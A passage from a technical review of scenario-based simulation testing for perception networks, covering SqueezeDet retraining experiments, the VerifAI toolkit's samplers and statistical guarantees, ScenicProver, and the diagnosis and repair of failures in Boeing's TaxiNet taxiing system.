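| Recall, original test set | 37.1 ± 2.1 | 37.0 ± 1.6 |

Precision on hidden cars rose by 6.1 points, and the scores on the original test set stayed the same. If the ± figures are standard deviations over the eight runs, the gain is about 2.5 standard errors, which is decent but not overwhelming evidence. The 1.6-point gain in recall is about one standard error and could be noise. The appendix has a stronger result using average precision, a single score that combines precision and recall across the detector's confidence levels. Average precision on hidden cars rose from 61.7 ± 2.2 to 65.8 ± 1.2, a gain of more than four standard errors.

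The new images and the test images also came from the same Scenic program and showed exactly two cars, while the Matrix screenshots often show many. The detector might therefore have improved from seeing more two-car scenes, whether or not one car hid the other.

A second experiment in the appendix largely answers this. Its ordinary training images also came from a Scenic program, which placed two cars at random. Recall on hidden cars was 82.1 ± 1.4 with no images from the hidden-car program. It rose to 86.9 when those images made up 10% of the training set, 89.7 at 20% and 90.1 at 30%, with no loss on ordinary two-car scenes. This time the detector improved mostly in recall, since precision was already about 95% and changed little. The extra images therefore helped with both ordinary training sets, but they corrected a different kind of error in each case.

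### One car detected as three

The last experiment started from a single failure. The detector trained on the 4,000 generic images had drawn three boxes around one car seen from behind at a slight angle, for a precision of one third and a recall of 100%.

They wrote the scene as a program, then made variants that each let some features vary and held the others fixed, with 150 images per variant. If precision improves when a feature is free to vary, its original value probably contributed to the detector's errors. Varying the car's model and colour raised precision to 80.3%. Adding a little noise to its position, heading and colour gave 62.8%, and moving the whole arrangement to other places on the map, which changes the background, gave 50.5%.

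Six more variants allowed closer comparisons. Fremont and colleagues made the comparisons in the first four rows below. The comparison in the last row uses their data, but they don't discuss it.

| Feature | What else was true | Precision, feature fixed | Precision, feature varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and colour | Background varied | 50.5% | 61.3% |
| Viewing angle | Car at any position | 58.9% | 67.5% |
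| Closeness to camera | Same viewing angle | 52.4% | 58.9% |
| Model | Car stayed close | 53.1% | 58.6% |
| Background | Model and colour varied | 80.3% | 61.3% |

The researchers concluded that the car's model, its closeness and the viewing angle all contributed, but that the model mattered little once the car was close. They took a 6.5-point difference as confirming that closeness matters, but called one of 5.5 points small. With 150 images per variant, the sampling error on such a difference is around 3 points, which is too large to support so fine a distinction.

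They also ranked the background as least important, yet the background accounts for the largest gap in the table. When the car models and colours varied, the detector did nearly as well at the original location as on generic scenes, but 19 points worse when the location varied too. The effect of the background apparently depends on which car is in view. Changing one feature at a time from a single starting image is a poor way to find such effects.

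### Retraining on the diagnosis

Next, the researchers replaced 400 of the 4,000 training images and retrained the detector. One set of replacements showed cars close to the camera, and another showed close cars at a shallow angle. As a baseline, they used classical augmentation by cropping, flipping and blurring the one misclassified image. They tested each detector on 400 generic images.

| Replacement images | Precision | Recall |
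|---|---|---|
| None | 82.9% | 92.7% |
| Classical augmentation | 78.7% | 92.1% |
| Close cars | 87.4% | 91.6% |
| Close cars at a shallow angle | 84.0% | 92.1% |

Retraining with images of close cars helped most, cutting false boxes from about 19 to 13 per 100 cars, though missed cars rose from about 7 to 8. Retraining based on the more exact diagnosis, which included the angle, helped less, and Fremont and colleagues suspect that the detector overfitted to the narrow range of angles.

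This evidence is weaker than that for hidden cars. The paper does not report how much these scores vary between training runs. In the Matrix experiment, precision on the original test set varied by 2 to 4 points between runs, so the gain of 1.1 points for the shallow-angle images means very little and the gain of 4.5 is only suggestive. The baseline is also easy to beat, because 400 copies of one picture, even when cropped and blurred, contain much less variety than 400 new scenes. A stronger baseline would have augmented many different training images.

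The published scores for the retrained detectors also cover only generic scenes, so they don't show whether those detectors still put three boxes on the original car. *In-Simulation Testing of Deep Learning Vision Models in Autonomous Robotic Manipulators* (2024), on robot arms, describes a more direct check, which is to rerun the failed simulations after fine-tuning and count how many now pass.

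The idea of retraining on failures is slightly older than Scenic. *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (2018) also used SqueezeDet, with 1,500 training and 750 test pictures from a simple image generator. The detector scored about 98% on both accuracy measures, but it did worse on equally large sets of generated counterexamples.

### Learning rules from many failures

Writing nine variants by hand takes time, and someone has to guess which features to vary. Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues (2019), in *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging Neural Network Based Object Detectors*, automated that part. They again used SqueezeDet and Grand Theft Auto V, and trained the detector on 10,000 game images. The method works as follows:

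1. Sample scenes from a scenario program and render them. Kim and colleagues used 950 images for learning rules and another 950 for testing them.
2. Run the detector and label each image correct or incorrect.
3. Attach the label to the scene's features, such as the time, the weather and each car's model, colour and position.
4. Learn a rule over those features that picks out mostly correct or mostly incorrect scenes.
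5. Write the rule back into the program as narrower ranges or extra requirements, which gives a new program for successes or failures.

An image counts as correct if the detector's F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, exceeds 0.8. With one car in the image, a single extra box lowers the score to 0.67, so the image counts as incorrect. But with four cars, a detector that misses one and makes no other mistake scores 0.86, so the image counts as correct. In one of the four test programs, a car abruptly changes into the ego's lane with three other cars in view, and an image in which the detector missed only the car changing lanes would still count as correct.

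Kim and colleagues tried two standard methods for learning the rules. A decision tree repeatedly splits the scenes with questions such as "is the car more than 11 metres away?", and each path through the tree is a rule. The second method, anchors, starts from one scene and looks for a short condition that guarantees the same label for similar scenes. It has to test many scenes, so the researchers ran it on a fast statistical stand-in for the simulator and detector. They also tested a "white-box" version of both methods, which first divides the labels according to which neurons inside SqueezeDet are active.

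In the simplest program, a car sits on a striped traffic island 5 to 20 metres from a fixed camera, and the detector was right in 65.3% of images. The best rule for success was that the car's x coordinate on the map is at least −198.1. The camera's x coordinate is −209.1, so the rule roughly means that the car is at least 11 metres away. The best rule for failure required a car within 8.84 metres, an x coordinate below −200.76 and a car model called Pranger. Under that rule, the failure rate rose from 34.7% to 87.2%. This detector had trouble with close cars, as did the one that drew three boxes around one car.

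| Program | Correct: original → best rule | Incorrect: original → best rule |
|---|---|---|
| Car on a traffic island | 65.3% → 89.4% | 34.7% → 87.2% |
| One car hiding another at a junction | 72.3% → 82.3% | 27.7% → 44.9% |
| Three cars merging, low sun | 61.7% → 79.4% | 38.3% → 83.4% |
| Car changing lanes abruptly | 89.6% → 96.2% | 10.4% → 57.3% |

The success rates come from the 950 test images, and the failure rates from 500 new images per refined program. Each figure is for the best of four methods, chosen using the same images, so all the figures are probably a little high. White-box information generally improved the rules for success but tended to make the rules for failure worse. Two of the 16 failure programs produced fewer failures than the original programs.

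A rule can also have a high failure rate but explain few of the failures. The best failure rule for the lane-changing program fixes the models of three cars and restricts three colour values. If the program samples the 14 car models and the colours uniformly, as Kim and colleagues describe, only about six in a million of its scenes satisfy that rule. Even the traffic-island rule, because of its condition on the car model, covers at most one scene in 14 and so at most about 18% of the failures. The paper gives that rule a "feature space coverage" of 69%, which therefore can't be the share of scenes it covers. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their failure rules had very low recall, in some cases zero.

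So the refined programs are good at producing more failures of a particular kind, which is useful for retraining, although the paper doesn't include a retraining experiment. They would be a poor guide to where the detector is safe, because an engineer who excluded every scene matching the failure rules would still be left with most of the failures.

The junction program had a different problem because the game added pedestrians that weren't in the program near the camera, and the detector often labelled them as cars. The researchers couldn't switch the pedestrians off, and the game didn't report their positions, so no rule could refer to them. Kim and colleagues suspect that this is why anchors did worse there, and they planned to move to a simulator that gave them more control, such as CARLA. They also note that all their programs used only uniform distributions and a fixed camera. A rule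 stated in map coordinates would have to be relearned for any other street.

*Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems* (2022) describes SEDE, a later method that also learns rules over simulator parameters and uses them to generate retraining images. SEDE starts from failures on real images instead of simulated ones.

### Newer detectors

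Nobody seems to have repeated either the SqueezeDet experiments or the rule learning with a current detector. Such work can be hard to replicate. In *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025), Formica, Gregis and colleagues tried to replicate a related technique, which learns which neuron values indicate a feature such as a parked vehicle. The original study had used Boeing's proprietary TaxiNet and a retrained car detector that its researchers had not shared, and the code was not public either. Formica and colleagues had to rewrite the code and test it on handwritten digits and lymphoma images, where the rules were right more than 99% of the time but found only 60% and 46% of the cases. These tests did not check the driving results.

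*CrowdSim2* (2023) compared two newer detectors from a widely used family, YOLOv5 and YOLOv7, in simulated sun, rain, fog and snow. They detected people slightly better in the sun. This matches the direction of the earlier weather result, but the effect is much smaller than the 13-point gap for SqueezeDet.

The closest parallel to the hidden-car experiment is *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI* (2024). The researchers trained the newer YOLOv8n on 9,000 real images of vehicles, then tested it on real images of vehicles facing directions missing from the training set. Adding 9,000 synthetic images that included those directions raised mean average precision from 90.0% to 94.6%, averaged over four training runs. Their further tests indicate that the gain did not come only from having more data.

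Synthetic images can also make a detector less accurate. In *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026), researchers trained the same detector on 86 real photographs of waste, then added synthetic images equal to 25% of that number. Mean average precision on the test set fell from 0.691 to 0.633 over four runs. Fremont and colleagues trained and tested on images from the same game, so their experiments could not have revealed such a loss on real photographs.

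## How VerifAI searches for failures and what its results prove

In the SqueezeDet experiments, the researchers chose which features to vary. VerifAI, an open-source Python toolkit, can let an algorithm choose instead. It simulates a scene, scores the outcome against a requirement, and can use the score to pick the next scene. Using the score this way can find failures sooner than random sampling. But the share of runs that fail then doesn't estimate the system's failure rate, because the algorithm no longer draws scenes with the probabilities in the scenario program.

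### From a scene to an error table

The user supplies a simulator, the system under test, a description of the environment and a requirement. VerifAI then repeats a cycle that Dreossi and colleagues describe in the paper introducing the toolkit:

1. A sampler picks a point in the semantic feature space. The user can define this space as a list of ranges and options, or with a Scenic program.
2. The simulator builds the scene, runs the system in it and returns a trajectory, a record of what happened at each moment.
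3. A monitor scores the trajectory. The score can be the robustness value of a temporal-logic formula or the output of the user's own Python function.
4. If the run violates the requirement, VerifAI adds the scene to an error table, with a row for each counterexample and a column for each feature.
5. The sampler picks the next point, with or without the help of the score.

Engineers can then look for patterns in the error table. For features with a natural order, such as distance, VerifAI offers principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the counterexamples vary most. For features without one, such as colour, it finds the most frequent values. Engineers need a comparison group to interpret these patterns. If 60% of the counterexamples contain a red car, that points to a problem with red cars only if they appeared in fewer than 60% of all the scenes sampled. *Parallel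 and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI* (Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes a later version of the toolkit that also keeps a table of safe runs, so engineers can make that comparison.

In the toolkit's first case study, a simulated car had to steer around a broken-down car and some traffic cones. A network based on SqueezeDet estimated the distance to the cones, and the simulated car changed lanes when the estimate fell below 15 metres. The search could vary the position and orientation of every object, the colour of the broken-down car, and the simulated car's cruising speed and reaction time. It found a crash in a scene where the broken-down car was orange, like the cones.

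Dreossi and colleagues explain this crash differently in the two versions of their paper. In the published version, the network mistook the orange car for the cones, so the lane change began too early and was never completed. In the preprint, the network failed to detect the cones and the lane change began too late. The counterexample is valid either way, because the crash happened in the simulator. But finding a failure does not explain it, and an engineer would need to know which account is right before trying to fix the network.

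### Letting the search set some of the values

A programmer can let VerifAI choose a value by changing one word of the Scenic program. In line 6 of the parked-car program, for example, `Range(5, 15)` would become `VerifaiRange(5, 15)`. VerifAI would then choose the size of the parked car's angle, and Scenic would still draw the car's model, colour and position at random. A junction program in the *ScenicRules* benchmark uses the same method to let VerifAI choose the ego's speed and braking force, while Scenic picks the junction and the lane.

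These external parameters get their values first, and Scenic then treats them as fixed and samples the rest as usual. A rejected scene never reaches the simulator, so it has no score. By default, Scenic reports a positive number to the sampler instead, so that the cross-entropy method learns nothing from the rejected scene. For other samplers that learn from scores, the programmer has to choose a suitable number.

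This arrangement makes a program harder to audit. A reviewer can see from `VerifaiRange(5, 15)` which angles are possible, but their probabilities depend on a separate setting, `verifaiSamplerType`, and, with some settings, on every earlier result. Two teams could run the same code on different detectors and test very different sets of scenes.

### How the samplers choose

Passive samplers do not use the scores. The simplest draws points at random. Another uses a Halton sequence, a fixed list of points that fills a range more evenly than random draws do. Over the range 5 to 15, the standard Halton sequence starts with 10, 7.5, 12.5, 6.25 and 11.25, and each new point falls into one of the larger remaining gaps. Scenic uses the Halton sampler by default for external parameters.

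Active samplers learn from the scores. The cross-entropy method divides each range into buckets, five by default, and moves probability towards the buckets that produce failures. Suppose the parked car's angle starts with a probability of 0.2 in each bucket. The sampler tries 6 degrees and gets a robustness value of −0.3, which is a violation. To update, it might multiply every probability by 0.9 and add 0.1 to the bucket that contains 6 degrees. (The 0.9 and 0.1 are illustrative.)

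| Angle (degrees) | Start | After one failure at 6° | After five failures in that bucket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–7 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| 7–9 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 9–11 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 11–13 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 13–15 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

After five failures, more than half of new scenes have an angle between 5 and 7 degrees. The sampler now readily produces more failures of the same kind, but it will be slow to find a different kind at 14 degrees.

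The sampler also keeps a separate set of probabilities for each feature, so it can't learn that two features matter only in combination. Suppose a detector fails on dark cars at night and pale cars at noon, but works on dark cars at noon and pale cars at night. Each colour and each hour then produces failures equally often, so the sampler has no basis for favouring any of them.

Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to all the scores so far and uses it to predict where low scores are likely. This suits slow simulators, because the sampler can use extra computation to choose each point. Simulated annealing moves from one scene to another and occasionally accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck. Dreossi and colleagues list it as passive, but the *Search Techniques* page of VerifAI's documentation lists it as active. The documentation's label fits the standard algorithm, which compares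 scores at every step.

Viswanadha and colleagues added a sampler based on the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines while still playing for money. Each bucket is a machine and each counterexample is a win. After t runs in total, the sampler picks the bucket with the highest value of

(share of runs that failed) + √(2 ln t / number of runs in the bucket).

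The second term is large for buckets that the sampler has rarely tried. After 100 runs, for example, one bucket might have produced 20 failures in 40 tries and another 1 in 5. The first scores 0.50 + 0.48 = 0.98 and the second 0.20 + 1.36 = 1.56, so the sampler tries the second bucket next, even though its failure rate is lower.

In seven driving scenarios, with 30 minutes of searching for each, this sampler found more counterexamples than the Halton sequence. It found slightly fewer than cross-entropy, but they were more widely spread. Running five simulations in parallel allowed roughly 3 to 5 times as many runs, which probably matters more in practice than the choice of sampler.

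### Several requirements at once

The bandit sampler can also handle several requirements with different priorities, such as avoiding a collision and staying under the speed limit. The user writes a rulebook, a graph showing which requirements outrank which. The sampler keeps the counterexamples that the rulebook ranks as worst so far and samples more often from the buckets that led to them.

Viswanadha and colleagues tested this at a junction where the ego had to stay at least 5 metres from each of five other cars. With a priority order and parallel simulations, the search found violations of all five requirements. When the cross-entropy sampler counted a run as a failure only if it violated all five, it found none. The two searches differed in both sampler and scoring, but the scoring alone would make the search harder, since a run that violated four of the five requirements did not count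 as a failure.

Long lists of requirements can produce high counterexample rates. *ScenicRules* tested two driving policies and found counterexamples in 77% to 99% of samples, depending on the policy and the set of scenarios. The benchmark counts a run as a counterexample if it breaks any one of up to 19 rules, including rules on passenger comfort and keeping to the centre of the lane, so a 99% rate is compatible with very few crashes.

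### Searching the network and the vehicle separately

Rendering images and running a network on them takes a lot of computation, and many of the network's errors are harmless. Two years before VerifAI, Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017) proposed compositional falsification, which first works out where an error could matter. They describe their work as the first to extend falsification to physical systems with machine-learning components.

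Take an emergency braking system whose network reports whether there is an obstacle ahead. The method replaces the network with two imaginary ones, one always right and the other always wrong. Neither needs images, so the simulations are cheap. For each starting speed and distance, there are three outcomes to consider:

- **The car stops safely with both.** The network's errors probably don't matter here.
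- **The car crashes even with the perfect network.** The fault lies in the brakes or the controller, and retraining the network will not help.
- **The car is safe with the perfect network but crashes with the other.** The network's answers decide the outcome.

Only the last group needs a second search, which looks through images for scenes that the real network gets wrong. A simulation of the full system then checks whether each error leads to a crash, because a single missed frame might delay braking by a few hundredths of a second and do no harm.

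The first case includes "probably" because an always-wrong network is not necessarily the worst one. A controller might cope with a steady error but oscillate if the network keeps changing its output. The split is therefore a good way to decide where to search, but it does not prove that the other regions are safe.

### Training on what the search finds

The error table can also supply new training images, an idea called counterexample-guided data augmentation in the 2018 SqueezeDet study. VerifAI can pick counterexamples at random, pick those most similar to one another, or use principal component analysis to generate new scenes along the directions in which the failures vary.

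Dreossi and colleagues recommend passive samplers for producing a varied set of images and active ones for quickly producing many similar counterexamples. Training on similar images can cause overfitting, as Fremont and colleagues suspected their shallow-angle images had. Engineers also need to test the retrained network on new scenes, because it may have memorised the old counterexamples.

### What a clean record proves

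One counterexample refutes the requirement in the simulator, but what a search without any failures proves depends on how it chose its scenes.

If each scene is drawn independently from the program's distribution P and the system fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in N runs is (1 − p)^N. After N runs without a failure, we can rule out, with 95% confidence, any value of p that makes this chance less than 5%. The largest remaining value is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N), or approximately 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 4,000 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure probability is 0.075%. For 99.9% confidence, the 3 becomes 6.9 and the bound rises to 0.17%.

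This bound is useful because it requires no knowledge of the network or the simulator. But it doesn't rule out rare, systematic failures. If one scene in 2,000 contains a motorcycle at dusk and the detector misses every such motorcycle, there is still a 14% chance that 4,000 runs will show no failures.

The bound also applies only to P. If motorcycles at dusk are really ten times as common as P makes them, the detector's real failure rate is ten times higher. More generally, if no scene is more than k times as likely in reality as under P, the bound for reality is k times the bound for P. This assumes that the detector fails on the same scenes in simulation as in reality, but simulated and real failure rates can differ.

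The bound doesn't hold for active search, because the scenes are neither independent nor drawn from P. In the VerifAI paper's cart-pole experiment, a learned controller had to balance a pole on a moving cart, and it failed in 38 of 1,000 runs. According to the figure's caption, VerifAI sampled the conditions at random, which would put the failure rate between about 3% and 5%. But the main text describes sampling guided by the score, and in that case the 38 failures don't give a failure rate.

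Viswanadha and colleagues calculate confidence intervals for Halton sampling but not for the active samplers, reasoning that Halton sampling approximates random sampling. However, Halton points are fixed in advance, so the usual formula is not strictly valid for them. Random draws are the better choice for an engineer who wants a guaranteed bound.

Reweighting can sometimes recover a failure rate from a biased search. Suppose 10% of scenes under P are at night, but the search runs 800 of its 1,000 scenes at night. It finds 40 failures at night and 2 by day, for a raw rate of 4.2%. Each night run should count as 0.1/0.8 = 0.125 runs and each day run as 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 runs. The corrected rate is (40 × 0.125 + 2 × 4.5) / 1,000 = 1.4%.

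This correction is called importance sampling. It requires knowing the probability with which the search chose each scene, and the search must have some chance of choosing every scene in P's support that could produce a failure. The corrected estimate can also depend heavily on a few failures. Here, the two daytime failures contribute 9 of the 14 weighted failures, so one more or one fewer daytime failure would change the estimate by about a third.

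### Combining proofs with tests

Random testing needs many runs for a strong bound, and any change to the system makes the old runs obsolete. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) reduces both problems by dividing a system into components and giving each one a contract with an assumption and a guarantee, such as "if the car ahead is at least 1.8 metres wide, the radar's distance is accurate to 0.1 metres". The evidence that a contract holds can be a proof in Lean 4 (a language for computer-checked mathematics), a set of random simulations, or the user's assertion.

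The main example is an emergency braking system that must stay more than 5 metres behind the car ahead. It has a radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the median of the three distances they measure. If the radar and the laser are both within 0.1 metres of the truth, the median must be too, however wrong the camera is. That argument covers about 35% of scenes, so only the remaining 65% need simulation.

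| Claim | Evidence | Lower bound on probability |
|---|---|---|
| Radar is accurate if the car ahead is wide enough | Assumed | 100% |
| Laser is accurate in clear weather | Assumed | 100% |
| Speedometer is accurate | Assumed | 100% |
| Filter returns the median | Proved | 100% |
| Car brakes fully if the measured distance is too short | Proved | 100% |
| Median is accurate in all other conditions | 197 failures in 3,643 usable runs | 93.3% |
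| Full braking slows the car as expected | Assumed | 99% |

The tool first combines the proved and tested scenes to show that the distance is accurate in at least 95.59% of runs. It then adds the maximum failure rates, 4.41% for distance errors and 1% for brake problems, to show that the system meets its requirement in at least 94.59% of runs. The tested bound and the assumed bound each hold with 99.9% confidence, and the tool multiplies these confidence levels to get 99.8% for the result. This multiplication relies on the two pieces of evidence being independent.

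In the same eight hours of simulation, testing without the sensor guarantees gave 91.55%. Vin and colleagues call this testing the system as a monolith, but their appendix shows that they tested only the distance estimate and again assumed 99% for the brakes. A test of the whole car might have given a higher figure, because a distance error of more than 0.1 metres does not always bring the car within 5 metres of the one ahead.

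The second example, a drone flying along a wall in wind, allows a cleaner comparison. The baseline simulated the whole drone 1,752 times without a failure, which gave a bound of 99.61% at 99.9% confidence. The combined method simulated it 1,738 times in difficult conditions, also without a failure, and counted another 1,980 sampled scenes as successes because the proof covered them. These 3,718 successes raised the bound to 99.81%. The gain came entirely from the unsimulated scenes, so it holds only if the assumptions about the sensors and the drone's response to commands are correct.

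Neither example includes a perception network. The braking system's "camera" returns the true distance plus a little random noise, and the drone's position sensors are noise models too. The paper therefore shows that the method of combining evidence works, but not what bound it would give for a real detector. The paper's guarantees also apply only to the simulated system.

In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) object that contract-based methods can't measure how safe a system is when a component breaks its contract. ScenicProver can estimate how often that happens, but in the braking example it has to treat every such run as a possible failure of the whole system, which makes the bound pessimistic.

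Writing the proofs may soon be the easy part of this work. Vin and colleagues spent significant time writing the braking system's proofs by hand, while the AI coding tool Claude Code wrote the drone proofs in a few minutes. Because ScenicProver generates the theorem statements and Lean checks the proofs, a reviewer doesn't have to trust the AI tool, but still has to decide whether the contracts and assumptions are reasonable.

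### The toolkit in 2026

VerifAI, the toolkit by Dreossi and colleagues, has supported Scenic 3 since version 2.1.0 (June 2023), and researchers are still extending it. In *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications* (2026), Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues added a prototype that reuses simulations across scenarios. It runs a driving policy separately on straight roads, curves, junctions and roundabouts, then estimates how the policy would perform on routes that combine them.

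A car reaches a junction at a different speed after driving along a straight road than it does in a simulation of the junction alone. The prototype corrects for this with importance sampling, and estimates the necessary probabilities from the simulation runs. Pomalapally and colleagues compared its results with direct simulation for seven composite scenarios and four requirements. Most estimates were within 6 percentage points, but the worst was off by 11.6.

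For fixed sequences of road segments, the prototype overestimated the probability of meeting the two safety requirements in nine of ten cases, by up to 7.8 points. In the tenth, the two figures were almost identical. The paper doesn't discuss this pattern. An engineer could use these estimates for quick feedback during development, but a safety argument needs a method that doesn't tend to overestimate safety.

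The time savings come from parallel runs and reuse. On average, the prototype generated 14.6 times as many runs in 15 minutes as direct simulation did. Its estimates were also closer to their long-run values. When both methods had the same total computing time for a single scenario, they were equally accurate.

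## Finding and repairing failures in an aircraft taxiing system

Researchers used VerifAI to search for failures in Boeing's TaxiNet taxiing system, trace their causes, retrain the network and test it again. Boeing had built TaxiNet as a simple prototype for a project of DARPA, the US defence research agency, and did not intend to deploy it.

A camera on the right wing points forward along the runway. A neural network uses each image to estimate the plane's cross-track error (its distance left or right of the centreline) and its heading error (the angle between its nose and the runway). A handwritten controller turns these two numbers into a steering angle. Fremont and colleagues ran the system in X-Plane, a flight simulator that supplied the camera images and the aircraft's movement.

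Boeing's engineers gave the university researchers the network without describing its training images, so the researchers couldn't aim their tests at known gaps in them. After a first round of experiments, the researchers learned the training settings, trained their own copy of the network and repeated all the experiments. The published numbers come from that copy, but both rounds led to the same conclusions.

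### Six features and their ranges

Each run lasts 30 seconds, and the scenario program sets only the conditions at the start.

| Feature | Distribution |
|---|---|
| Sideways position | Uniform, up to 8 m left or right of the centreline |
| Distance along the runway | Uniform, 0 to 2,000 m |
| Heading | Uniform, up to 30° either side of the runway's direction |
| Time of day | Uniform, 6 am to 6 pm |
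| Clouds | Six types, from clear to stormy |
| Rain | None with probability 2/3, otherwise uniform from 25% to 100% |

The researchers judged these runs by the weaker of the two requirements, which gives the plane 10 seconds to get within 1.5 metres of the centreline. They chose starting positions from which the plane could always do this. The pass rates therefore measure how well TaxiNet recovers from a poor start, not how often it meets Boeing's own, stricter requirement.

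Scenic can't check weather values for consistency, so the program samples cloud type and rain together. In dry scenes all six cloud types are equally likely, and in wet scenes only rain-bearing types occur. If a clear sky never comes with rain, its probability is 1/9, which is the 2/3 chance of a dry scene times the 1/6 chance of a clear sky in one. A reviewer can calculate this probability from the program, and it affects how many test runs had strong shadows.

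According to a footnote, the researchers set the 25% minimum because X-Plane seemed to draw no rain below about that value. A reviewer who missed the footnote might think they had judged drizzle harmless. With the full range, about a quarter of the "wet" scenes would have looked dry. The minimum makes the program describe the images more accurately, but it also means that nobody tested TaxiNet in light rain.

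### More than 4,000 runs

Fremont and colleagues drew more than 4,000 runs at random, totaling over 33 hours of simulated taxiing. TaxiNet met the requirement in 55.2% of them, and in 9.1% the plane left the runway. Failures were common enough to find by random sampling, but the researchers still needed to know why they happened.

VerifAI had stored the features and the robustness value of every run. Because there were only six features, the researchers didn't need its automatic analysis and plotted the robustness value against each one.

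The plane passed almost all runs in the late morning but consistently failed to track the centreline in the early morning. The researchers attributed this to dim light but did not describe a separate test of that explanation. Watson and colleagues later found supporting evidence. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly for 91.25% of images in a bright dataset but only 53.87% in a dark one.

The plane's starting distance along the runway mattered only between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres. When it started there, it veered off the runway completely, with a typical robustness value of about −30, so at some point it was more than 30 metres from the centreline. The airport map shows another runway crossing at about 1,450 metres, and in the simulated images the crossing hides both the centreline and the edge markings.

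About 7.5% of the starts fell in that stretch, so the crossing could account for most of the 9.1% of runs that left the runway. But a reviewer who read only the program would not know about the crossing, because the program gives just a distance from 0 to 2,000 metres, and the crossing exists only in the simulator's map of the airport.

### The plane's own shadow

At 8 am, TaxiNet did much worse under dark stratus clouds than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm it did much worse under the clear sky. Brightness couldn't explain the poor afternoon results, because the system did very well at noon.

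The researchers compared images from different hours and noticed that the plane's shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. Clouds make the shadow much fainter. They suspected that the shadow was confusing the network, and tested this in three steps:

1. They wrote a program with a clear sky and a fixed starting position, so that only the time of day varied.
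2. They ran it with VerifAI's Halton sampler, to get evenly spread test times.
3. They ran the experiment again with shadows switched off in X-Plane.

With shadows on, performance fluctuated strongly through the afternoon. With shadows off, the fluctuations disappeared. This is the most convincing diagnosis in the study, because the two experiments differed in a single setting, unlike the SqueezeDet tests at sunny noon and rainy midnight. (The setting removes every shadow in the scene, but on an open runway the plane's own is presumably the one that matters.)

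The program's six features do not include the shadow, which X-Plane computes from the position of the sun, the clouds and the shape of the plane. Someone therefore had to look at the pictures to find the cause. A method that learns rules over the program's features, like the one Kim and colleagues used on SqueezeDet, could at best have found that TaxiNet fails under clear skies at certain hours. That rule would be wrong for a runway pointing in another direction, where the shadow enters the picture at different times.

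It would also have been easy to miss in the overall score. If one scene in nine has a clear sky and half of those are in the afternoon, only about 220 of the 4,000 runs show a clear afternoon.

### Replacing the network with the true position

A plane can miss the centreline because the network misjudges its position or because the controller steers badly. To separate these causes, Fremont and colleagues reran the counterexamples with the true cross-track and heading errors in place of the network's estimates. The plane then met the requirement every time, so they concluded that the network's inaccurate estimates had caused all the failures.

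In *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty and Bansal (2022) made the same comparison for a different taxiing network in X-Plane. They divided the plane's position and heading into a grid of about a million starting points and calculated which ones would lead it off the runway, first with the network's estimates and then with perfect ones. The network added many failures, especially near the runway's edges. But even with perfect estimates, a plane that starts too near the edge and points outwards can't turn back in time, so retraining the network can't fix those failures. Fremont and colleagues had excluded such starts when they chose their ranges, which is why using the plane's true position could prevent every failure in their runs.

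Their conclusion also assumes that the controller is fixed. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) compares several steering controllers for a taxiing plane whose network makes errors. One responds strongly to cross-track error, so when the network misjudges the plane's position, the controller over-corrects and steers the plane off the runway. Another responds so strongly to heading error that the plane drifts off course while apparently aligned with the centreline. Adjusting the controller might therefore have prevented some of TaxiNet's failures, even though the network made the original mistake.

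### Retraining with the same program

To retrain the network, the researchers sampled new scenes from the scenario program and took one image from each. They trained from scratch, using the same settings and number of images as for the original network.

| Training images | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Scenario program, random sampling | 82% | 3.9% |
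| Scenario program, Halton sampling | 83% | 0.6% |
| Scenario program, more images from hard stretches | 86% | 0.5% |

Most of the improvement came from training on images drawn from the program. This training also removed the dependence on time of day within each cloud type. However, the test runs came from the same program, so the retrained networks had trained on exactly the distribution of starting conditions that the test used, and the original network may not have.

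Random and Halton sampling gave nearly the same pass rate, but Halton sampling cut the share of runs that left the runway from 3.9% to 0.6%. If both networks had about 4,000 test runs, the number that left the runway fell from roughly 156 to 24, which is far too large a drop to be due to chance in the choice of test scenes. It could still be due to chance differences in training, because the study reports only one result for each method and doesn't measure how much results vary between training runs.

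Neither network handled the runway crossing well. The researchers therefore changed the program to produce more images from the stretch around it, between 1,200 and 1,600 metres, and from the first 400 metres, where the retrained networks also had trouble.

| Start along the runway | Share before | Share after | Change in images per metre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–400 m | 20% | 35% | × 1.75 |
| 400–1,200 m | 40% | 10% | × 0.25 |
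| 1,200–1,600 m | 20% | 50% | × 2.5 |
| 1,600–2,000 m | 20% | 5% | × 0.25 |

This raised the pass rate to 86%. At the crossing, the plane rarely left the runway, though it still typically strayed several metres from the centreline. Over the rest of the runway, the new network did worse than both earlier ones, probably because most of that stretch now had only a quarter as many images as before, as the table shows. Fremont and colleagues suggest that a larger training set might help.

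Whether the third network is best depends on where planes start. The overall score weights every metre of the runway equally as a starting point, so the Halton network might do better at an airport where planes seldom start near the crossing. A reviewer can still see exactly what the researchers changed, because the two programs have the same support and differ only in four probabilities.

### Letting the search write the program

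The researchers chose those four probabilities by hand after looking at the plots. They also tried to learn the probabilities by running VerifAI's cross-entropy sampler on the network trained on randomly sampled images.

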